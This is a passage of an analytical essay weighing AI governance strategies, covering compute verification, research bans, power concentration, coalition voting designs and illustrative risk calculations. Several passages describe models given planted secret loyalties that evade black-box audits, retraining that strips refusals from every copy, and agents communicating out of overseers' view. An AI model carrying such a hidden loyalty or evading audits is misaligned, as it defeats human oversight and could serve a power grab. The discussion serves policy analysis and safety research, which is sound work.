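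The average rate might exaggerate what a small hidden site could do. Scher cites evidence that several of the most important algorithms benefit small and large training runs differently, so the site might not get the full gain.

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved. That would keep legal training below the dangerous level, but it would not help inspectors find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones are less affected, because inspectors follow each chip individually, no matter how few a violation requires.

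If tracking worked, a cheat would have only the chips it had hidden before the treaty began. Even if a tenth of these failed every year, better algorithms would more than make up for the loss, because they would cut the number of chips needed to train a given model by almost two-thirds a year at Epoch's central estimate. This is why MIRI wants to slow progress in algorithms as well.

### Research that needs few chips

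A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Scher reports a study of the innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are useful. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for a government to keep track of.

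Most of these researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but admits this is speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would lengthen the halving time from eight months to almost seven years. The actual slowdown might be smaller, because the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue and AI could do some of the work of those who stopped.

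Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban or check compliance with it. Companies known to do similar work could let software scan their code for forbidden methods, and inspectors could review research before publication. MIRI's draft would also require training above 10²² operations to use only techniques from an approved list. A secret team that discovered a better algorithm then couldn't use it openly in a large data centre, because inspectors would see that the method was new. The team would have to find enough hidden chips to run it.

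AI that can do research makes compliance harder to verify, because a secret project would need fewer experts and could run its AI on relatively few chips. Screening what people do with models in known data centres would intrude on ordinary customers, and a government could use the same system to look for dissidents. Scher therefore prefers automatic screening that passes a case to a person only when it finds a possible violation.

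The treaty would also have to define which research it forbids. A power sensor can show that a chip is training a model but not whether the training method is new. Many experiments could improve either a medical model or a general one, and a government might describe forbidden work as medical research.

### Checking a coalition's own members

Members of a cautious coalition would need most of the same tools, because a company that obeys a shared speed limit falls behind if another member secretly ignores it. Baker and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have sometimes broken promises to invest in safety. An honest company can also be wrong about what its own chips are doing, as OpenAI was when its agents shared a message board for months.

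Verifying compliance would be easier with American companies than with China. American courts can order searches, and employees can report violations without fleeing the country. But the companies are competitors, so an evaluator who visited both OpenAI and Anthropic could carry ideas from one to the other. Methods that protect military secrets from a rival government could also protect trade secrets from a competitor.

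If the members were countries, the United States would have to accept inspections too. The Federal Reserve estimated that the country had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in 2025, so its allies would have more reason to worry about American cheating than about one another's.

The coalition would find some limits much easier to check than others. Chip records and power sensors could help enforce a cap on training. Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI improves AI, which would require evaluators to know what a company's models were working on. A sensor can't show whether a model is writing a customer's website or designing its own successor. Embedded evaluators could find out, but only if companies gave them the full access they promised.

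The coalition would also have to watch China, because members could slow down safely only while they stayed ahead of it. If China had not joined, it would have no duty to admit inspectors or install monitoring devices. Members would have to rely on trade records, satellites, spies and whatever models Chinese companies chose to release, so they would know less about China's progress than about each other's.

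## Who would hold power under each strategy

Even if alignment succeeds and AI reliably obeys whoever operates it, the strategies differ in who the operators are and who could stop them. Inspectors, for example, might confirm that a government is keeping to a limit on AI, but would not stop it from using the AI it already has against its own people.

| | Unilateral lead | Cautious coalition | Global treaty |
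|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | A president, a few executives, or both | Each member's leaders, or a joint board | Mainly the American and Chinese governments |
| Who can refuse? | Courts, Congress and staff, while the project still needs people | Other members, if they hold votes, chips or keys | Either superpower |
| Who has no say? | Other countries, including most allies | Non-members, and small members on most questions | Other countries, at least at first |
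| How could people undo it? | Through courts and elections, while officials still enforce the results | By renegotiating on an agreed date | By consensus, or by leaving |

### A unilateral lead

Concentrated power does not have to lead to dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

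The usual explanation is that rulers have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient drones would have attacked the building. A government could lose this check gradually and for good reasons, by replacing tired pilots, overworked officials and expensive researchers with AI, until there might be no one left in the chain of command who could refuse an illegal order.

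*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone could give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve everyone but works for one person at a critical moment. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to out-plan and out-hack their opponents.

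AI could also make a coup harder. A plotter can look for soldiers willing to obey illegal orders, but if every copy of a model has learned to refuse them, the plotter has no copies to recruit. However, whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal from every copy at once.

#### One project or several

Aschenbrenner wants the leading American developers to merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this would concentrate power for three reasons. No Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose the merged project's wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, leaving the rest of society weaker in comparison. It would also work more closely with the White House, making the government and the project less independent of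 each other.

Several competing projects might cut back on safety to beat one another, though regulation could reduce this. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project could probably guard its model weights better, but it would also be a more tempting target. Pooling compute might speed up a single project, but bureaucracy might slow it down. Forethought concludes that centralising development is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that the question is very unclear.

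A law could require a single project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, disclose what its AI can do, and stay out of political lobbying. These rules would help only while the government kept them in place. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a powerful project might ignore its rules. Forethought had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

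#### Danger from the developers

Leaving AI to private companies has its own risks. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a privately built AI would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's governing structure. A chief executive might outwit, win over or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, corporate boards were not designed to govern countries.

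A company is still less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the state starts with far more force and can watch the company and take it over. A takeover would create a government project, probably in a hurry.

An executive might avoid a takeover if the army already relied on the company's AI and that AI was secretly loyal to him. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include insiders among the people who might corrupt a model. They think current models are not yet capable of scheming on someone's behalf but might be soon. They describe four defences:

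- securing the systems that developers use to build and run AI;
- checking the training data;
- examining the finished model;
- monitoring what the model does in use.

They judge all four to be "significantly underdeveloped". In tests on small open models, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside audits mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data found it. Auditors therefore need access to the training data, which a developer who had planted a loyalty would want to withhold.

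### Would a rival's victory be worse?

Defenders of a democratic lead can accept all these dangers and still want the United States to win, because they see lasting dictatorship as close to the default outcome if China wins. One party already controls China's courts, army and press, so a leader with superintelligence would not need a coup to rule for life. An American leader with the same aim would have to defeat the courts, Congress and the voters.

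That is a strong reason to care who wins, but it does not justify every measure that might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 30% chance of winning against several American projects. A Chinese victory has a 90% chance of producing a lasting dictatorship and an American one has a 5% chance. The total risk is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%.

If merging the American projects cut China's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, the merger would reduce the total risk as long as the danger from an American victory stayed below about 16%. But if China's chance stayed at 30%, any increase in the danger from an American victory would raise the total risk, even though nearly nine-tenths of the original risk came from China. Forethought thinks a merger would do little to help the United States win, because China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal American models.

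### A cautious coalition

Amodei's coalition would leave each member in charge of its own affairs, so it would rely mostly on each country's courts and voters to stop a leader from misusing AI.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a coalition with more control over its members. The members would build advanced AI together and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The design is based on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites.

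Each country's votes would depend on its ownership share. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could therefore block a major decision. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need all eight other founders to reach 67% without outside support.

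The coalition would back up these rules with physical controls. Every founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. But the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run, and half the computing power would be on American soil, where American soldiers could seize it. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips, so the other founders could not disable the American half.

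#### Would the members stay democratic?

Forethought gives two reasons to think a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. First, each member fears domination by the others, so it will demand checks and balances. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random.

If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five did would be about one in 1,100. But the United States would have a majority of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions regardless of what most of the leaders wanted. The chances are also not independent, because a movement that wins power in one democracy often inspires similar movements in others. The draft treaty has no rule for expelling a founder that stops being a democracy.

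Admitting every country as an equal would not necessarily be safer. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. These are opinions about government in general, though, and even in the likely member countries nearly a third of people approved.

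Forethought also argues that the largest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including everyone else adds only about one more. This argument may be less convincing to voters in Indonesia, a democracy that is not one of the founders.

The founders would treat their arrangement as temporary. The draft requires permanent terms within five years of advanced AI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so that countries can design them with more knowledge and AI's help. Intelsat also began with interim terms, but satellites never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners. If advanced AI gave it that power, the partners would have little to bargain with when negotiating the permanent terms.

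#### What excluded countries would accept

Non-member countries would stay in good standing if they did not attack members and got permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. In return, they would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% reserved for these countries would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, China would get slightly less than 1% of the total.

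China could also join and buy more, but even with the entire 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision alone. It would give up its own superintelligence project in return for a minority stake and a promise of restraint that Patell and Guest think is hard to make credible. The offer would probably appeal more to a small country such as Uruguay, which could never build frontier AI and so would give up far less.

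### What middle powers can demand

Forethought argues that the allies' bargaining power comes from what the United States needs to stay ahead of China. They can offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They can also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

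Many of these threats look unlikely today. The Dutch government would hurt one of the country's most important companies if it stopped ASML from selling to American customers, and it relies on the United States for defence. Forethought replies that governments would take greater risks if they thought superintelligence was near, and that the United States might give way to a weak threat because it would still control most of the project. Allies would do better to bargain early, since an American superintelligence might find ways to do without them.

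Countries that simply side with one superpower may have to adopt its standards and lose access to its rival's technology. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let countries influence and develop AI in their own interests. Chatham House warns that relying on a superpower is a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. The US government showed how quickly access can change in 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5.

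In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. That could make them richer, but a hospital system built around an American model would be in trouble if Washington cut off access. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool their resources and concentrate on AI for areas such as health care, transport and telecommunications, where control matters more than cost. This would protect essential services, but it would not give these countries a say in how anyone used superintelligence.

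### A global treaty

Under MIRI's draft treaty nobody would have superintelligence, so whoever captured the treaty's institutions would gain much less than the winner of a race, but would still control who could train large models and which research was legal. The American and Chinese council would appoint the technical staff's director, set the budget and settle disputes. MIRI would also let the staff test new models in secret. The director would release details only if necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, so the staff might know more about AI than most governments.

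Each superpower's veto makes it hard for either to capture the council alone, but it does not protect other countries from the two of them acting together. They could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed to preserve their own position. They could also approve exceptions for their own companies, since the treaty allows special training runs for purposes such as safety and medicine. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the council could approve fundamental changes. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give up the means to pursue superintelligence.

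The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. That is mildly reassuring, but the agency can't order a country to shut down a reactor, while the staff of the body MIRI proposes could pause a training run.

Governments might also misuse the treaty at home. Each would need an agency to enforce the research ban, and other governments would have little reason to object if the agency also watched dissidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that a government could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. It suggests narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards, and notes that the United States already uses similar powers when it carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. Those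 precedents don't show that the safeguards would prevent abuse.

The draft's main defence is that the alternative is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one against a coalition whose members can block each other's decisions.

A treaty also leaves open who will control superintelligence once the halt ends. Even if a jointly monitored project then built it, countries would have to agree on who votes in the project, who controls access to the system and who can switch it off. They might have decades to prepare, but if the council never admitted new members, the United States and China could still set the terms for everyone else.

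## Criteria for comparing the strategies, and how the ranking changes

A treaty might give more countries a say than a race would, but that does them no good if China never signs it or leaves after two years. A fair comparison has to cover six things:

- the risk of catastrophe, which includes loss of control, misuse and war
- who ends up with power, and whether that becomes locked in
- the benefits lost to delay
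- feasibility, or the chance that the strategy achieves its aim
- the harm done if the attempt fails
- optionality, or how easily one can switch to another strategy later

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on the first two criteria.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
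| Light-Touch | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Threat of Sabotage | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |

The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column. Anyone who accepts these ratings should therefore prefer it, whether they worry most about extinction, war or dictatorship. But the table has no column for how likely a halt is. Barnett and Scher, who advocate one, list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Their critics can accept every rating and still argue that a halt is very unlikely, or that a failed attempt would do harm.

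One way to judge a strategy's feasibility is to count the conditions it depends on. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a forum post, finds that the halt depends on the fewest of the four scenarios. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US National Project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have a 48% chance of meeting all seven. But counting can mislead, because some conditions are much harder to meet than others. A treaty that needed only American and Chinese consent would still probably fail if the chance of getting that consent were 10%.

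The benefits lost under a treaty depend on how much it stops. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a story about the Plan A slowdown, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the story, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. These figures come from a story written to recommend a plan, so they are weak evidence. If they are even roughly right, a slowdown would give up far fewer benefits than MIRI's halt.

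### A ranking by alignment difficulty and time

Martin, Bullock and Katzke worked out in 2024 when each of their three strategies would be best. They start with an ordered list of goals:

1. Avoid human extinction and any lasting future in which suffering outweighs flourishing.
2. Avoid locking in a system much worse than today's liberal democracies, such as a permanent surveillance state.
3. Avoid locking in any values unnecessarily, even good ones.
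4. Leave room for moral and political progress.

The later goals matter only once the earlier ones are safe. Taken literally, this would justify any increase in the risk of dictatorship in exchange for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. The three authors call the list a set of heuristics, so they probably don't mean it that strictly. The list doesn't include delayed cures, although elsewhere they count lost benefits against a moratorium.

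They then vary the number of years until AI can replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task, and the difficulty of alignment on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new ideas or has no solution.

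| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger rules, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, at least in the first ten years | Cooperative Development |

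Cooperative Development, in which many developers work under common rules, does best when advanced AI is far away, because the rules need time to mature and defences need time to spread. If advanced AI is close and alignment is easy, the authors worry more about terrorists and hostile states, which a dominant American or allied project might hold back. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins, and they favour a moratorium. They also lean towards a moratorium when advanced AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

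The table does not include a cautious coalition. It would probably do best if alignment is moderately hard, because an extra year or two of work could then determine whether alignment succeeds. The authors say these middle cases need the most further study.

The ranking rests on two large assumptions: all three strategies are feasible in principle, and the reader has no preference among them before considering difficulty and time. The authors admit that the second assumption is unrealistic. For example, someone who expects a race to end in a world war should still oppose racing when alignment is easy, only less strongly. The table therefore shows whether each factor strengthens or weakens the case for a strategy, but it isn't enough to decide which one a government should choose. The authors also think advocates would find it easiest to get governments to adopt Cooperative Development and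 hardest to get them to adopt a moratorium, but the ranking doesn't account for this.

The entries are also the authors' judgements from 2024, unsupported by data. At the time, the authors gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline. If advanced AI is now less than five years away, only the first column applies, and it does not include Cooperative Development, their recommended default.

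### What if nobody knows how hard alignment is?

To use the table, a reader must know which cell applies. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because losing control of AI is so much worse than waiting for it. On this view, racing makes sense only for someone extremely confident that alignment is easy. The commenter made an exception for a moratorium likely to prevent safe AI from ever being built.

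One of the authors replied that a moratorium can fail. A country might stop, lose its lead and then face a dangerous AI built by someone else, when it could have used that lead to develop defences. He thought a half-successful moratorium would be the worst result if alignment is feasible. But he conceded that a moratorium would probably do better in a model that included uncertainty about both difficulty and time.

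A calculation with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, assuming an 80% chance that alignment is easy.

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue a lead | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Pursue a moratorium | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The lead is safer in the more likely case, but the moratorium is safer overall. With these numbers, a 15% chance of hard alignment is enough to favour the moratorium, which supports the reader. The author's reply concerns the 60%. If a moratorium would probably collapse, pursuing one might carry an 80% risk when alignment is hard. Its overall risk would then be 24%, and the lead would be safer. The two positions are compatible, because the reader's point is about how likely hard alignment is and the author's is about how well a moratorium would work.

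### Three questions and eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, asks three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence or level off for a long time? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The table summarises what the essay suggests for the United States in each.

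| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, and China races | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest possible export controls; perhaps agree on mutual restraint | Race defensively, strengthen defences and work with China to keep superintelligence from terrorists |
| Superintelligence, and China does not race | Protect the lead and slow down when safety requires it | Use a brief lead to build defences or block others, or hold back |
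| No superintelligence, and China races | Invest for a long contest and sell American AI widely | Compete mainly to spread AI abroad, perhaps by publishing safe versions |
| No superintelligence, and China does not race | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains | Compete for customers, as with 5G mobile networks |

Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when Washington introduced its main chip controls in 2022, so he has a stake in how well they work. The essay also defines success partly as keeping America's advantages over China. It mentions a treaty only as a possible "mutual restraint agreement", which the authors expect to be fragile.

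If superintelligence is possible, recent evidence points towards the world in which catching up is fairly easy and China is not racing. China is about seven months behind and has closed part of the gap by copying, and Rendall and colleagues do not see it racing. In that world, Sullivan and Feldman see a somewhat stronger case for holding back, although China might race in secret. Policy can also move a country from one world to another. Better defences against copying would make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence.

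The three questions don't cover alignment difficulty. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, a question could be added about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. That could be too late for a treaty, which might take years to negotiate.

### A worked comparison

The next table uses invented numbers to show how feasibility and the harm from failure combine with the risk of catastrophe. Success means that the United States gets ahead and stays there, that a coalition keeps both its limits and its lead, or that a treaty takes effect and holds. The total risk is

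(chance of success × risk after success) + (chance of failure × risk after failure).

For the lead, this is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 40% = 31%.

| | Chance of success | Risk after success | Risk after failure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral lead | 60% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| Cautious coalition | 40% | 15% | 33% | 25.8% |
| Global treaty | 10% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |

The coalition ranks first, although the unilateral lead is more likely to succeed and a successful treaty would be safer. Small changes in the estimates can change this ranking. The treaty becomes the best choice once its chance of success exceeds about 17%. But if a failed treaty leaves a 40% risk instead of 30%, the treaty's total risk rises to 36.5%, the highest of the three, and it would need about a 41% chance of success to rank first.

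The treaty's ranking therefore depends partly on when it fails. If talks collapse before anyone has stopped building, the United States is roughly where it started. If a treaty collapses after five years, the American lead may be gone and a rival may have hidden chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its plan would cede the American lead. Suppose an early failure leaves a 28% risk and a late one 46%. If eight failures in nine are early, the average is the 30% in the table. If half are late, the average is 37% and the treaty's total is 33.8%, which is worse than the total for a unilateral lead.

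Fear of a Chinese victory changes the ranking in another way, because the table does not count dictatorship as a catastrophe. Suppose an official thinks that failure of any strategy would add the same risk of permanent Chinese domination. This adds the least risk to the lead overall, because the lead fails least often. If the added risk after a failure is above 26 percentage points, the lead ranks first. Someone who fears an American dictatorship more would instead add to the risk after a successful lead, and the lead would fall further behind.

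The same calculation can include the benefits lost to delay. If the delay from a successful treaty is as bad as five extra percentage points of risk, the treaty needs a 21% chance of success to rank first, up from 17%. The increase is small because the delay occurs only if the treaty succeeds.

Published estimates can differ even more widely than the invented ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. If these were the only two cases, each extra percentage point in the chance of cooperation would cut the risk by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.25 in the invented example.

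Yet Greenblatt would put most effort into plans that need much less political will. The strategy with the safest outcome is not always the best one to work on. If a year of campaigning raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 1.1%, a campaigner might do more good by spending that year working inside an AI company.

### Changing strategy later

A government that is unsure which situation it is in will want a strategy it can leave later. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think Cooperative Development is the easiest to leave, since governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium. Racing is much harder to leave, because it destroys the trust that an agreement needs. The table applies similar reasoning to the strategies compared here.

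| Switch | How hard? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition to lead | Easy | Members drop their limits |
| Coalition to treaty | Moderate | Rules and evaluators already exist, but China must agree |
| Lead to coalition | Moderate | The leader can slow down while it is well ahead, but needs a law to bind its own companies |
| Lead to treaty | Hard | Rivals have started crash programmes and doubt the leader's promises |
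| Treaty to coalition | Moderate | Members can raise the limits together, but the old lead may be gone |
| Treaty to lead | Hard | A departing country has to give up its chips |

Martin, Bullock and Katzke call a switch from a moratorium to a race infeasible. That is too strong, because treaty drafters fear that a country will break out of a moratorium to race. MIRI's rules for departing members are meant to make such a breakout difficult.

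Optionality also makes promises less credible, so a government that wants other countries to rely on its promise has to give up some freedom to break it. If the United States can leave a treaty easily, China has less reason to trust it and may hide some chips as insurance. A coalition has the same problem if its members can drop their limits quickly.

An option is useful only if there is time to carry it out. If a treaty took two years to negotiate and the first clear evidence that alignment is hard came six months before superintelligence, a government that waited for that evidence would conclude the treaty 18 months after superintelligence. Barnett and Scher ask how a US National Project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. Officials whose careers depended on the project would have a reason to read ambiguous test results as good news, so it would help to decide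 in advance which results would stop the work, and to let outsiders judge them.

Switching strategies later could lower the risk further. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the United States starts with a coalition and there is a 10% chance that China later joins a treaty that holds. The total risk is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25.8% = 23.7%, lower than for any of the three strategies alone. Starting with treaty talks and falling back on a coalition gives the same result, provided the talks do not use up the lead. So the order matters only if trying the first strategy makes the second less likely to work. A hostile coalition might make China less willing to sign, and a unilateral halt during the talks might leave too little of a lead for a coalition.

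### Actions that serve several strategies

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, then check which policies would also work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the guess was wrong. Governments can use the same test to compare a unilateral lead, a cautious coalition and a global treaty.

| Action | Unilateral lead | Cautious coalition | Global treaty | Reversible? |
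|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Stops spies from erasing the lead | Keeps outsiders from overtaking | Keeps forbidden models from spreading | Yes |
| Track advanced chips | Makes export controls work | Does the same, and helps members check one another | Helps inspectors find hidden sites | Yes |
| Test models independently | Tells the leader when to slow down | Shows whether members keep the limits | Helps decide when a halt can end | Yes |
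| Build much larger data centres | Strengthens the lead | Strengthens the lead | Gives inspectors more chips to watch | Partly |
| Publish a frontier model's weights | Gives the lead away | Gives the lead away | Spreads a model that nobody can recall | No |

The first three actions help whichever strategy a government chooses, although protecting weights has the drawback of weakening deterrence by sabotage.

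Holden Karnofsky recommended a similar list in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023): alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. He thought people worried about extinction were paying too little attention to standards and security. The careful projects were the most controversial item, because many of the same people thought that building frontier AI did more harm than good, even when the builder was careful.

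Barnett and Scher make the same kind of argument for their Off Switch. Even a government that expects alignment to be easy might want the ability to stop AI development after a terrorist attack or during a crisis with China. The argument is strongest for the parts of the Off Switch that governments need anyway, such as chip tracking. Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres is a bigger step, and a government that expects to win the race will see less reason to take it.

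Whether an action looks safe under uncertainty depends on which futures one considers. Sullivan and Feldman say that computing power, energy, manufacturing and talent matter in most of their eight worlds. But in all eight, the United States is trying to stay ahead or make the most of its lead. If a treaty is a serious possibility, rapidly increasing the number of chips is no longer harmless.

Openness can be just as hard to judge. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A, with its "radically transparent" research, is the least bad plan he knows of. Transparency would let each country see what the others were doing. But the plan also aims to be reversible, and governments can't make published research secret again. If the treaty collapsed, more countries could join the race.

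### What a developer can choose

A company can decide how fast to build, what to release, whom to let inspect its models and what to ask governments for, but it can't sign a treaty or block chip exports. Its best choice may therefore differ from the state's, even if both want the same outcome. For example, a chief executive could want a global halt and still keep building for fear of less careful competitors.

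Whether that is a good reason depends on how the company affects everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 20% chance of building superintelligence first and would then face a 20% risk of catastrophe. Its competitors would face a 30% risk. If the developer stays in the race, the total risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%, slightly below the 30% if it quits. But its presence may push its competitors to hurry. If that raises their risk above 32.5%, the developer makes the world less safe by taking part. Nobody outside the companies can measure this effect, and the people inside have careers and shares that depend on the answer.

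Developers also influence which strategy the state chooses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a report that called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, a fivefold rise in military AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It finds that the report had a lasting influence on policy and on who carried that policy out. Anthropic likewise urges Washington to avoid "squandering our advantage" over China. Anthropic may be right, but the best choice for Anthropic is not necessarily the best choice for the state.

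Some steps a developer can take help under any national strategy. It can protect its model weights, report accidents and give evaluators full access before it knows whether its government wants a race or a treaty. Greenblatt stresses the role of company staff and leaders because, where political will is weak, they will do much of the safety work that gets done.

Slowing down requires a bigger sacrifice, but a developer could announce that it will pause for six months if its main competitors do the same. The offer wouldn't put it at a disadvantage, because it would pause only if they did too. Antitrust law could still be an obstacle, so the companies would need the government's help even for this.
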